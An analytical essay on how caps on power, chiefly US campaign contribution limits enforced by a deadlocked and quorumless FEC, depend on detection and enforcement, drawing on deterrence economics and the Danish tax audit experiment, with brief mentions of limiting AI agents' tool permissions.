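# How far caps on power depend on detection and enforcement

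## What a cap on power is and how it can fail

A cap on power is a rule that limits how much of something a person, an organization or a government may hold or use. Legislatures and regulators have set limits on political donations, the size of banks and the risks they take, the conduct of monopolists, factory pollution, surveillance and war. Some caps are set in units such as dollars, tons or days. Others describe a kind of conduct and leave a court or an official to decide when someone has gone too far. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also limit the computers and tools that an AI agent may use. A designer could also try to build a limit into the system's objective by adding a power penalty, a term that lowers the system's score as its measured power grows.

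A cap on power sometimes fails because the authorities miss offenders or let them off, and more inspectors or larger fines may then help. But inspectors and fines change nothing if the activity has lawfully moved to a place the rule does not reach, or if a court has struck the rule down. To know how far a cap depends on detection and enforcement, we need to know which part of it failed.

### A contribution limit

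The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces US campaign finance laws. An individual could give a candidate's campaign committee up to $3,500 per election, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The primary and the general election count separately, according to the law firm Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025), so one donor could give one candidate up to $7,000 over the cycle.

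The $3,500 limit is the cap. The capped party is the person, firm, government or AI system to which a cap applies, in this case both the donor and the campaign committee, which may not keep anything above the limit. The capped quantity is what the cap measures, which here is dollars from one individual to one candidate for one election.

The rule limits dollars to prevent the exchange of money for political favors. That is the only purpose the Supreme Court accepts for limits of this kind, according to a legal commentary, Mondaq's *Supreme Court Invalidates Limits On Political Party Coordinated Expenditures*. The rule counts checks because, unlike favors, they leave a record. A donor can therefore obey the limit and still seek a favor some other way. Most caps have a similar gap between the quantity they measure and the harm legislators wanted to prevent.

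### The stages of a cap

For a cap to work, someone has to measure the capped quantity and notice when it is over the limit. Someone with authority must then decide to act and apply a sanction, and someone must undo the breach. A different person may carry out each of these five steps, and their interests may differ.

The campaign committee checks gifts against the contribution limit. According to the FEC's *Remedying an excessive contribution*, the committee must deposit a gift within 10 days after the treasurer receives it or send it back. It must also work out whether the gift takes the donor over the limit, which the FEC encourages it to do within 30 days. The result is a self-report, meaning that the capped party supplies the value. A third-party report would come from someone who holds a separate record and gains nothing from a false one. A bank makes this kind of report when it tells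 the tax authorities how much interest it paid a customer. A campaign committee's record is separate from the donor's, but the money is the committee's own income, so it could gain from a false report.

The FEC learns of possible breaches through sworn complaints, which anyone can file, referrals from other agencies, and confessions from committees that believe they have broken the law. It generally audits a committee only if the committee took part in a publicly financed presidential campaign or if its reports appear to fall well short of the rules. Detection therefore depends heavily on outsiders, including rival campaigns, who read the published reports. A breach's detection probability is the chance that someone discovers it and traces it to the right party.

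Detecting a breach does not oblige anyone to act on it. According to the US Federal Election Commission's account of its enforcement programs, at least four of its six commissioners must vote in favor to open an investigation, find probable cause, settle, or file a lawsuit. No statute sets a deadline, and the 149 cases the commission closed in fiscal year 2017 took an average of 15.3 months.

The FEC's sanctions are fairly weak. Apart from one limited program of administrative fines, it cannot fine anyone. It negotiates a civil penalty with the offender or sues in federal court, where it must seek a penalty within five years of the violation. The 149 cases it closed in 2017 brought in $1,189,300 in negotiated penalties, about $8,000 per case.

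A committee that accepts too large a contribution can undo the breach before any official hears of it. It has 60 days from receipt to refund the excess, unless the donor redesignates it to count toward another election or reattributes it to the other holder of a joint account. The committee may not spend the doubtful money in the meantime. For an honest committee that miscounted, correcting the mistake ends the matter. If the excess is discovered two years later, a refund still returns the money, but the committee has already bought its advertising and the election is over.

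### What "binding constraint" means

Every one of these stages may have something wrong with it, and reformers can rarely fix everything. Economists who study poor countries face the same difficulty, and they have a term for the place to start. In *Growth Diagnostics* (2005), Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco considered an economy with many distortions at once, such as taxes, tariffs and market failures. They wrote the effect on welfare *u* of a change in one distortion τⱼ as

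du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

The number λⱼ is the direct gain from shrinking distortion *j* a little. The sum adds up the side effects on every other distorted activity *i*, where μᵢˢ is the value society puts on a little more of that activity and μᵢᵖ is the value private parties put on it. Side effects can cancel the gain. If a country cuts the tariff on an input while still protecting the finished product, it makes an already oversized industry more profitable and may end up worse off. Since nobody can work out all the side effects in advance, the three economists advise reformers to look for the largest λ, the most binding constraint.

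The largest distortion need not have the largest λ. A heavy tax on foreign borrowing does little harm in an economy where nobody wants to invest. The judgment is also comparative, as Santos and Hani (2021) argue about education in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*. A country's schools can be poor without being what holds it back. Thailand added less schooling than Ghana or Mexico, yet its income boomed while Ghana's stagnated.

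For a cap, the binding constraint is the stage (the rule, the measurement, the decision or the sanction) whose improvement would raise compliance most. Compliance here means serving the purpose of the rule, because people can meet a limit on paper while evading it in substance. The warning about side effects also applies to caps, since stricter counting of one kind of gift may push donors toward a kind that nobody counts.

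If compliance with a cap rises after a change in measurement while penalties stay the same, then poor detection was holding compliance back. An independent second measurement that finds breaches the reported figures hid is weaker evidence, because the authorities might ignore the new breaches as they ignored the old ones.

Weak enforcement is the more likely cause when known breaches accumulate and offenders continue openly. A good test is a case where measurement continues while the enforcer gains or loses the ability to act. The FEC is close to such a case. CBS News reported in *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) that since May 2025 the commission has lacked the four members it needs to open an investigation or approve a penalty. Its staff still collect and publish campaign finance reports, while the backlog of cases rose from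 154 to 307 in a year.

The doubling of open cases is weaker evidence of increased violations than it looks, because cases pile up when none are closed. The increase of 153 is smaller than the 180 cases that the commission closed in the 12 months before the votes stopped. The modest number of new cases doesn't prove that donors are still following the rules either, because people may not bother to complain to an agency that cannot respond. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now runs the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that seeks stronger enforcement, told CBS News that he sees "more boundary-pushing than we would otherwise see". He is well placed to know, but he has a cause to argue and was giving an impression rather than a count.

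The remaining possibility is that the cap fails because of the rule itself. One way to test this is to imagine that the authorities caught and promptly punished every breach. If what worried the legislators would continue much as before, the problem lies in the rule rather than in detection or enforcement.

### Four failures

The simplest way a cap can fail is that nobody sees the breach. Federal law prohibits contributions in the name of another person, which can hide a breach of the contribution limit. A donor who has already given a candidate the $3,500 limit could hand a friend the same sum to contribute to that candidate. The committee's books would then show two lawful gifts from two people, with both amounts correct. Exposing the donor would take a record from elsewhere, such as the friend's bank statement.

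A breach can also go unpunished when it is in plain view. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that by December 2026 the FEC had more than 300 cases waiting, nearly a third of them approaching the five-year limit. These cases are allegations, and a working commission would surely dismiss some of them, but with only two members the FEC can neither dismiss cases nor punish breaches.

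An activity can also change into a form that the rule does not count while keeping its substance, which is called regulatory arbitrage. A donor who has reached the $3,500 limit can openly and legally give a million dollars the same afternoon to a super PAC, a political committee that spends independently of candidates and may accept unlimited sums. Detection and enforcement still matter, because federal law bars officeholders from controlling a super PAC. In September 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint alleging that President Trump controls one, MAGA Inc., and cited his remark that its funds were "my money that I control". A spokesperson for MAGA Inc. denied any impropriety. To stop regulatory arbitrage, an enforcer has to notice that the activity has changed form and then either show that the old rule still covers it or persuade legislators to widen the rule.

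Finally, legislators may repeal a cap or judges may strike it down. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits* (2026). Those limits had ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate. Better detection or stricter penalties could not have prevented the ruling, because they only help against breaches of a limit that is still in force.

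The ruling left the $3,500 limit and the disclosure rules in force, but it made the limit easier to get around. A donor may give a national party committee $44,300 a year, and the party may now spend as much as it likes in consultation with the candidate. The earmarking rules, which treat a gift that the donor directs to a particular candidate as a gift to that candidate, remain a partial barrier. Enforcing them again depends on detection, because someone has to find out what the donor told the party.

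Counting penalties will not distinguish these failures, because a limit produces no fines when everyone obeys it, when nobody monitors it, or when the body that enforces it cannot vote.

### Why power is harder to cap than speed

Someone who exceeds a cap on power can often use the excess to influence whoever enforces the cap, whereas a driver who breaks the speed limit gains no say over the traffic police. For example, money helps to win elections. The president nominates the members of the Federal Election Commission and the Senate confirms them, so the officials who fill the commission have mostly run for office under its rules.

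The FEC's loss of its quorum illustrates this dependence. In January 2025 one Republican commissioner resigned to work for Vice President Vance. Weeks later Trump removed the Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, who called the removal illegal. A second Republican resigned that spring, leaving the commission one member short of a quorum, and a third left in October. Trump nominated two replacements in February 2026, and a Senate committee did not advance them until December 1. This does not prove that anyone set out to disable the contribution limit, since three of the four departures were resignations and Trump did nominate successors. But the commission's power to act depended throughout on decisions by people whose campaigns it regulates.

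Presidents also gained more freedom to remove such officials in late June 2026, when the Supreme Court loosened the limits on removals from independent agencies. Trump soon dismissed two members of the Election Assistance Commission, and the White House cited the ruling, according to NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026). The commission certifies voting systems and has no role in contribution limits, but the same removal power extends to the agencies that enforce caps.

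Enforcement can also fail in less obvious ways than the removal of an enforcer. An enforcer can stop defending the rule. When the challenge to the coordinated spending limits came before the Supreme Court, the FEC sided with the challengers, who included Vance, a Senate candidate when he joined the suit in 2022. The Court had to appoint an outside lawyer to argue for the limits. Capped parties may also shape the enforcer when it is created. Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Election Commission* recorded a long-running dispute about the agency's design. Critics saw modest fines, slow procedures and deadlocked votes as failures, while others replied that Congress had designed the agency that way. Both views can be true, and the members of Congress who designed it were also candidates. Economists and political scientists use the term capture when a regulated party gains influence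 over the body that enforces the rule, but here the regulated parties had influence from the start.

Delay therefore does more harm here than it does with ordinary offenses. A member of the House who won a seat with the help of an unlawful gift could run for reelection twice before the five-year limit ran out, and would vote on the FEC's budget in the meantime. The usual measure of deterrence is the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection times the sanction actually suffered. When someone breaches a cap on power, the breach itself can later lower both.

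### The cases

Eight of the nine cases in the table concern people and institutions, and the last concerns AI agents. In most of the nine, the capped party does the measuring or pays whoever does it.

| Case | Capped quantity | Who measures it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign contributions | Dollars from one donor to one candidate per election | The committee that receives the money | The FEC, by four votes, and federal courts |
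| Bank capital | A bank's risk-weighted assets in relation to its own funds | The bank, with models that supervisors approve | Bank supervisors |
| Bank risks outside the rules | The risks that supervisors count against a bank | The bank, in accounts that supervisors examine | Bank supervisors and the authorities that write the rules |
| Wells Fargo, 2018 to 2025 | The company's total assets | Wells Fargo, in its reports to the Federal Reserve | The Federal Reserve Board |
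| Monopoly | Market power and the conduct that protects it, with no fixed number | Antitrust agencies and expert witnesses, largely from company records | Government agencies and private plaintiffs, through the courts |
| Pollution | Emissions or discharges from a plant | The plant, an auditor or an automatic monitor | Environmental regulators |
| Corporate fraud | False statements in accounts, with the limit at zero | Managers, then an auditor whom the company pays | Securities regulators, prosecutors and shareholders who sue |
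| Surveillance and war | Searches of private communications; days of hostilities without approval from Congress | The agencies that search; the president, who reports to Congress | A special surveillance court; Congress |
| AI agents in 2026 | The systems and tools that an agent has permission to use | The developer, from its logs; operators of outside systems, from theirs | The developer that runs the agent; operators who can block it |

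## Detection, penalties and offenders who cannot pay

In all nine cases a capped party can weigh what a breach would bring in against what it would probably cost. Jeremy Bentham analyzed that choice in 1789, but economists then mostly neglected it until the late 1960s. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense when it promises more than any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs, not their psychology. Becker counted tax evasion and other white-collar offenses as crimes, so his reasoning also applies to a bank or a campaign committee.

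### Becker's condition

Let g be the gain from a breach, p the probability that the authorities detect and punish it, and F the fine. An offender who is risk neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters, goes ahead when g is greater than p times F. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, state the rule in this form. The fine therefore deters the breach when

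p × F ≥ g

The expected penalty is the probability of being fined multiplied by the size of the fine. For someone neutral about risk, a 10 percent chance of a $100 million fine is just enough to deter a breach worth $10 million, and so is a 50 percent chance of a $20 million fine. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a percentage increase in the fine than to an equal percentage increase in the probability, and that the reverse holds for people who like risk.

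Detection is expensive because it takes police, auditors and judges. Fines cost society almost nothing because they only move money from one party to another. As long as a fine is less than everything the offender owns, the government can therefore raise it and spend less on detection without weakening deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best fine for risk-neutral offenders is their entire wealth.

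Actual penalties are far lower. Polinsky and Shavell cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on American corporations averaged 33 percent of the harm the corporations caused, though it left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. They also cite an estimate that the probability of arrest for drunk driving is about 0.003. They suggest that deterrence is probably too weak in both areas.

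They do not recommend stopping every breach, however. The last few breaches cost a lot to prevent, and society loses little by allowing them because the offender's gain nearly equals the harm. This reasoning counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society, which some scholars dispute. Their objection is strong for caps on power. Legislators who limit donations do not regard the favors a donor might buy as a benefit that offsets the harm, and leaving out that benefit strengthens the case for strict enforcement.

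### A fine larger than the offender's assets

The argument for rare but enormous fines needs offenders who can pay them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people who can't. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. Shavell was writing about compensation for accidents, but the same limit applies to fines. If A stands for the offender's assets, Becker's condition becomes

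p × min(F, A) ≥ g

where min(F, A) means whichever of the two is smaller.

For the breach worth $10 million, with p at 0.1 and a fine of $100 million, a rich offender faces an expected penalty of $10 million, so the breach doesn't pay. An offender with assets of $20 million faces an expected penalty of only $2 million and comes out $8 million ahead on average. Raising the fine to $1 billion wouldn't change this, because the offender still couldn't pay more than $20 million. The breach pays until p reaches 0.5, so deterring this offender requires better detection rather than a larger fine.

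In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate two problems that they say scholars long treated as one: offenders who escape detection and offenders who cannot pay. The distinction matters for policy because authorities who catch only one offender in ten can in principle make up for it by multiplying the fine by ten, but that correction fails when the offender has run out of money.

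How well a penalty deters a firm that cannot pay in full also depends on the kind of rule. Suppose an accident would cause $100 million of harm, the firm responsible has $40 million, and $3 million of precautions would cut the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. The precautions are worth taking because they avert $5 million of expected harm. If the firm must pay for every accident, they save it only 5 percent of $40 million, or $2 million, so it skips them. If it owes money only when it was careless, its expected loss is $4 million without the precautions and nothing with them, so it spends the $3 million. Shavell proved the general version of this result. Most caps resemble the carelessness rule, since a party that stays under the limit owes nothing. They therefore have some deterrent effect even on parties with modest assets.

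Neither rule works when the offender has very few assets, and Shavell reviewed several remedies. The law can extend liability to a parent company or an employer with more assets, threaten individuals with prison, or require safety measures directly. It can also require insurance or a minimum level of wealth. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found drawbacks in these last two. A wealth requirement may shut out people who would have behaved well. Compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful if the insurer can see how careful they are, and less careful if it can't, so this remedy also depends on detection.

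Authorities can also penalize dangerous conduct before it causes harm. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10 percent chance of causing a $10 million spill. A penalty for the spill would have to be $10 million, which the firm may not have. A penalty for using the tank would only have to be $1 million, the expected harm. Inspectors would then have to find substandard tanks, which may be harder or easier than detecting spills, depending on the tank.

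None of this helps much against a government agency. Any fine it pays comes out of public funds, and the officials who decided on the breach may lose nothing.

### Delay, and gains that nobody can take back

The calculation above assumes that the offender keeps the $10 million after being caught. If the gain is cash, and a court can seize it along with the $20 million of other assets, an offender who is caught loses $30 million, and the breach is no longer profitable once p reaches one third. If the gain is a won election or a finished war, a court cannot seize it, and the threshold stays at one half.

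Delay further raises p, the probability of punishment needed to deter the breach. Suppose that the fine falls due in five years, that the offender discounts future money at 10 percent a year, and that the owners withdraw profits as they arise, so the firm never holds more than $20 million. The present value of losing that sum is $20 million divided by 1.1 to the fifth power, or about $12.4 million, so p must be about 0.81. If the fine falls due in eight years, the present value of the loss is about $9.3 million, which is less than the gain, so the breach is profitable even if punishment is certain.

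| Offender's position | Value today of the loss if caught | Detection probability that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay the $100 million fine | $100 million | 0.10 |
| Has $20 million, and a court can also seize the gain | $30 million | 0.33 |
| Has $20 million and keeps the gain | $20 million | 0.50 |
| The same, with a five-year delay | $12.4 million | 0.81 |
| The same, with an eight-year delay | $9.3 million | None |

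The relevant p is the chance of punishment after the breach. Suppose the offender would face a 60 percent chance of punishment as an ordinary citizen but only a 40 percent chance after winning office with unlawful money. The $20 million penalty would be enough to deter the offender at 60 percent but not at 40 percent.

### Why offenders report themselves

It may seem odd that a capped party would ever report its own breach. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, explained when it makes sense. An offender who confesses pays a reduced sanction r for certain. An offender who keeps quiet pays the full sanction s with probability p. A risk-neutral offender therefore confesses only if

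r ≤ p × s

When the probability of detection, p, is 0.1 and the full sanction is $20 million, an offender will confess if the penalty for doing so is at most $2 million. If p is zero, the offender will not accept any penalty for confessing, so leniency for confession works only when the authorities have some independent way of finding out about the offense.

Where they do, confession saves money. Suppose the authorities oversee 1,000 firms, 200 of which commit a breach, and examine one firm in ten at $50,000 each. Without confessions, they carry out 100 examinations for $5 million. If they set r, the penalty for confessing, at $2 million, the 200 offenders confess, the authorities examine one in ten of the remaining 800, and the cost falls to $4 million. The same firms still commit the breach, because the $2 million they pay for certain equals the expected penalty they faced before.

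Kaplow and Shavell then allowed for offenses of different severity, where someone might confess to a lesser breach to hide a greater one. If r̄ is the penalty for admitting the worst offense and rᵢ the penalty for admitting offense i, the authorities should examine people who admit offense i with probability

pᵢ = (r̄ − rᵢ) / (s − rᵢ)

In the model, if the penalty is $2 million for admitting the worst offense and $20 million for a false report found on examination, the enforcer should examine 10 percent of the parties that report no breach. It should examine about 5 percent of those that admit an offense with a $1 million penalty, and none of those that admit the worst offense.

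In practice, offenders often do not report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the penalty reduction for confessing may be too small, that offenders may underestimate their chances of being caught, or that they may know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. The last possibility is a problem for anyone who relies on self-reports, because offenders whose breaches are best hidden have the least reason to report them. A firm may also stay silent because it does not know it has broken the rule.

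### When the inspector has a choice

So far we have assumed that the authorities fix p in advance and keep to it. An inspector who decides each morning whether a visit is worthwhile behaves differently. Suppose an inspection costs the agency $100,000 and catching a breach is worth $2 million to it. The firm gains $10 million from a breach and loses $20 million if an inspector finds it.

| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
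|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm 0, agency −$0.1 million | Firm 0, agency 0 |
| Firm breaches | Firm −$10 million, agency +$1.9 million | Firm +$10 million, agency 0 |

No fixed pair of choices lasts. If the firm always complies, the inspector stops visiting, so the firm starts to breach, the inspector comes back, and the firm complies again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options. If the inspector visits with probability p, the firm is indifferent when 10 − 20p = 0, so the inspector visits half the time. If the firm breaches with probability q, the inspector is indifferent when 2q − 0.1 = 0, so the firm breaches 5 percent of the time. In general, p equals the firm's gain from a breach divided by the penalty, and q equals the cost of an inspection divided by the value of catching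 a breach.

The penalty does not appear in the formula for q. If the firm had enough assets to lose $40 million, the inspector would visit a quarter of the time instead of half, and the firm would breach just as often. Cheaper inspections would reduce breaches, and so would an agency that cared more about finding them. Under Becker's condition, a higher penalty should reduce breaches, because the authorities hold p steady while the fine rises.

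The right account depends on whether the inspector can bind itself to a schedule. An agency that publishes a random schedule covering slightly more than half of all firms, and follows it, will stop all breaches. It will then find nothing year after year, and legislators may conclude that they are wasting their money. The game exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because many inspectors follow a routine and don't recalculate before each visit.

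### More offenders than the enforcer can handle

Becker measured the output of police and courts by the number of offenses that end in conviction, which is the probability of conviction, p, times the number of offenses. A fixed budget limits that output, so p falls as offenses increase.

Suppose that 1,000 firms could each gain $10 million from a breach and would each lose $20 million if punished, and that the agency can handle 100 cases a year. If 100 firms or fewer commit the breach, the agency punishes them all. If 150 do, the chance of punishment, p, is about 0.67 and the breach still doesn't pay. At 200 firms p is 0.5, and the expected loss equals the gain. Each further offender lowers p and makes the breach more profitable for the others, and if all 1,000 firms join in, p is 0.1.

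Universal compliance and universal breach are both stable. When no other firm breaches, a firm that does is certain to pay a $20 million fine for a $10 million gain. When every firm breaches, one that stops gives up $10 million to avoid an expected penalty of $2 million. The same law, fine and budget can therefore result in almost complete compliance or almost none. A temporary breakdown in enforcement could push an industry from compliance to breach, and the breaches would continue after the agency had recovered.

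The result assumes that the agency can see the breaches and lacks only the staff to pursue them. If it has to audit firms at random, 100 audits among 1,000 firms give a p of 0.1 whether ten firms are cheating or 900, so a firm is no safer when more firms cheat. Two stable outcomes are therefore more of a danger when enforcement is limited by the capacity to decide cases or impose sanctions than when it is limited by the capacity to measure breaches. They are hard to demonstrate. A recession, for example, might increase offenses and cut the enforcement budget at the same time, which would look much like an industry past its tipping point.

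An overstretched agency can concentrate its effort on some offenders. Polinsky and Shavell mention auditing only taxpayers whose last names begin with certain letters. In the example, the agency could announce that it will pursue only 200 named firms. Each of them would then face a p of 0.5 and stop offending. The agency would then have cases to spare and could add the next 200 firms to its list while keeping up the threat against the first group. The approach is unfair to the firms named first, and it fails if the agency can't persuade firms that it will follow through.

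### The Danish tax experiment

Tax evasion offers unusually good evidence on detection because a tax agency can audit people at random. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes such an experiment in Denmark, with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The agency thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

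According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the audits found that people evaded tax on 37 percent of the income that only they reported, but on just 0.3 percent of the income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income. By a rough calculation from these figures, people evaded tax on about 2 percent of all income, and nearly nine tenths of that was income that only they reported.

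This fits Becker's condition if p is the probability of detection rather than the audit rate. When an employer has already reported a salary to the tax agency, a false return contradicts the agency's record, and detection is nearly certain without an audit. Using the audit rate as p would lead one to expect widespread cheating. Polinsky and Shavell calculated that, with an audit rate of 1.7 percent and a penalty of 20 percent, an American who underpaid tax by a dollar in 1995 could expect to pay back about two cents.

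NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the research, attributes the low evasion to this reporting system and not to Danish honesty. That is probably right, although the experiment assigned audits and letters at random, not types of income. People who earn money that nobody else reports, such as the self-employed, may therefore differ from salaried workers in other ways. But only an enormous difference in honesty could explain a gap between 0.3 and 37 percent. Auditors also miss some hidden income, so the true figure for self-reported income is probably higher.

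The random assignment gives firmer evidence on how people respond to the threat of detection. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) reported that people who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income afterward. The letters also increased the income people declared, and the increase was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit.

### Firms that comply when inspections are rare

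Pollution control seems to contradict Becker's condition. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out what is now called the Harrington paradox: regulators rarely inspected most plants and seldom fined the violators they found, yet most plants appeared to comply most of the time. If firms comply despite weak enforcement, better detection and larger fines might do little to improve compliance.

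Harrington's own explanation was that regulators treat firms according to their records. A firm with violations goes on a list for frequent inspection, and a period of good behavior takes it off. Firms on this strict list have a stronger reason to comply than any single fine provides, because a clean record returns them to the lenient list, whose firms are rarely inspected. The model explains compliance on the strict list better than on the lenient one, where a firm may still profit from breaking the rules.

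The puzzle may also be smaller than it looks. Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle examined Norwegian enforcement records in 2006 and found that minor violations were common and seldom punished, while serious violations, which carried a credible threat of harsh punishment, were rare. This is roughly what Becker would have predicted. Estimates of compliance in other countries often rely on firms' own reports, and a firm that exceeds its emissions limit may also misreport.

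Firms may also overestimate p. In a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that a fine against one mill reduced violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills took notice. Publicly fining one firm may therefore deter many others, an effect the average fine per inspection does not measure. The Danish taxpayers also changed their behavior after an audit.

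Some managers obey out of conscience or fear of bad publicity. Becker allowed for differences in people's willingness to break the law, but this explanation is hard to test, because almost any behavior will fit the condition if a researcher may count shame, reputation and future inspections as part of the penalty. Explanations based on what regulators did, such as Harrington's lists and the Norwegian prosecutions, are easier to check.

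### Certainty and severity

Judges and criminologists have long held that a greater chance of punishment deters crime more than a harsher punishment does. Becker cited support from Smigel and Ehrlich, who in the 1960s compared seven serious crimes across American states. States where punishment was more likely or more severe tended to have fewer offenses, and likelihood usually had the larger effect. Becker concluded that offenders must like risk.

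Part of the apparent effect of certainty may come from differences in record keeping. Becker defined p as convictions divided by offenses, so a state that records its offenses more completely will seem to have more crime and a lower p, even if the real chance of conviction is the same as elsewhere.

Later research avoided some of these problems by studying sudden changes in policing, and it reached similar conclusions. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of the deterrence literature concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Much of this evidence concerns lengthening prison sentences that are already long. Polinsky and Shavell note that people discount the distant future and that the first period in prison may carry most of the stigma, so a tenth year adds little to the threat.

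The judgment-proof problem is another reason that certainty can deter more than severity, even if offenders don't like risk. Once a fine exceeds what the offender owns, raising it further has no effect, while every increase in p still raises the expected penalty. This applies to a thinly funded political committee or a shell company. For a large bank that pays fines easily, severity may matter as much as certainty, and we can learn little about such a bank from research on street crime. The Danish letter experiment is closer to the situation of a capped party that reports on itself, but it varied only the stated chance of an audit, not the penalties, so it doesn't show how taxpayers would have responded to larger fines.

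## Campaign contribution limits and the Federal Election Commission

Campaign committees report their own income, as self-employed taxpayers do, but the Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes their reports. A candidate's committee must name every donor whose gifts add up to more than $200 over the election cycle. Anyone can then total what one person gave, and rival campaigns have good reason to do so. A donor who openly exceeds the limit by giving a candidate $10,000 for one election is therefore easy to catch.

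The limit of $3,500 per election is one of several. An individual may also give up to $5,000 a year to an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which raises limited sums and passes some of the money on to candidates. Corporations and unions may not give candidates money from their own treasuries.

The FEC told Congress in its budget request for fiscal year 2026 that more than 16,000 committees file reports. They reported 45 million transactions in fiscal year 2012 and 503 million in 2024, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). By January 2026 the agency had 250 employees, its smallest staff since 1990. Software can compare a donor's gifts with the limit, so the staff shortage probably hurts investigations more than routine checks.

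### Six commissioners and four votes

Congress created the FEC in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. Commissioners serve six-year terms and may stay on after their terms end, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission*. No party may hold more than three of the six seats, and enforcement takes four votes, so commissioners from one party cannot investigate or punish anyone without a vote from outside their party.

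Supporters of the design see this as its main merit. A party that controlled the FEC could open an investigation of an opponent shortly before an election, which would hurt the opponent even if the case later collapsed. Ten former Republican commissioners used this argument in a November 2026 letter to the Senate majority leader, which Greenwood (2026) described in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*. They wrote that Republicans had long defended the structure because it prevents either party from "exercising biased control" over campaign finance enforcement.

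The protection that keeps three commissioners from punishing an opponent also lets them shield an ally, because a three-to-three vote usually ends in dismissal. Because a split vote does not decide whether the conduct was legal, it leaves the law unclear, and other campaigns may take the dismissal as permission.

Complainants can get around a blocked commission only by going to court. If the commission dismisses a complaint or fails to act within 120 days, they can ask a federal court to declare this unlawful. If the court does so and the commission still does nothing for 30 days, they can sue the alleged offender themselves. Tom Moore, a former FEC staff member, told NOTUS that this mechanism exists "precisely for moments like this one". But it is slow, and complainants must pay for the lawsuit. Since 2018, the federal appeals court in Washington has also declined to review dismissals that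 commissioners justify as a choice about which cases to pursue.

### How often the commissioners split

Deadlocks were once rare. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, reported in 2017 that the commissioners had deadlocked on about 3 percent of substantive votes in cases closed in 2006 and about 30 percent in those closed in 2016. Many agency observers date the change to 2008, when the Senate filled several seats at once and the new Republican commissioners read the law more narrowly than their predecessors had. Ravel was criticizing her Republican colleagues, but the votes she counted are public.

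Commissioners have answered that they agree more than 90 percent of the time. Critics reply that easy cases raise the figure. Suppose the commission closes 180 cases in a year, and 150 of them concern late reports, missing disclaimers or complaints without evidence. The commissioners agree on all 150. The other 30 concern issues that divide the parties, either secret donors or illegal cooperation between a candidate and an outside group, and the commissioners deadlock on half of them. They would still have agreed in 165 of 180 cases, or 92 percent.

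The 90 percent figure is also weak because commissioners may be agreeing to dismiss cases. A better test would be how often four commissioners voted to investigate when the FEC's lawyers recommended it.

Before the current lapse, the FEC last regained a quorum in December 2020. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer, told NPR at the time that the coming resolutions were "likely to be partisan deadlocks" (Connecticut Public, 2020). The commission's pending cases then fell from 452 in 2021 to 161 in April 2025, according to Campaigns & Elections' *New Chair Takes Over a Paralyzed Federal Election Commission* (2025). Cases that end in deadlock also leave the backlog, so the drop doesn't show that Noti was wrong.

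### Limits that the courts removed

The commission's divisions matter only for rules that are still in force, and judges have been removing rules since the 1970s.

| Decision | Effect on the limits |
|---|---|
| Buckley v. Valeo, 1976 | Upheld limits on contributions; struck down limits on what candidates and independent groups may spend |
| Citizens United v. FEC, 2010 | Struck down the ban on independent election spending by corporations and unions |
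| SpeechNow.org v. FEC, 2010 (a federal appeals court) | Struck down limits on gifts to groups that only spend independently, which made super PACs possible |
| McCutcheon v. FEC, 2014 | Struck down the limit on one donor's combined gifts to all candidates, parties and PACs |
| FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate, 2022 | Struck down the $250,000 limit on repaying candidates' loans to their own campaigns with money raised after the election |
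| NRSC v. FEC, 2026 | Struck down the limits on party spending in coordination with candidates |

McCutcheon left the limit per candidate in place but let a rich donor give the maximum to many more candidates. In the 2026 elections one person could lawfully give $7,000 to a party's candidate in each of the 435 House races and 35 Senate races, about $3.3 million in total.

The NRSC case began in November 2022, when two Republican party committees, J.D. Vance and Representative Steven Chabot sued the FEC. The full appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the limits in September 2024. It said it had to because the Supreme Court had upheld the same limits in a 2001 case known as Colorado II and had never overruled that decision.

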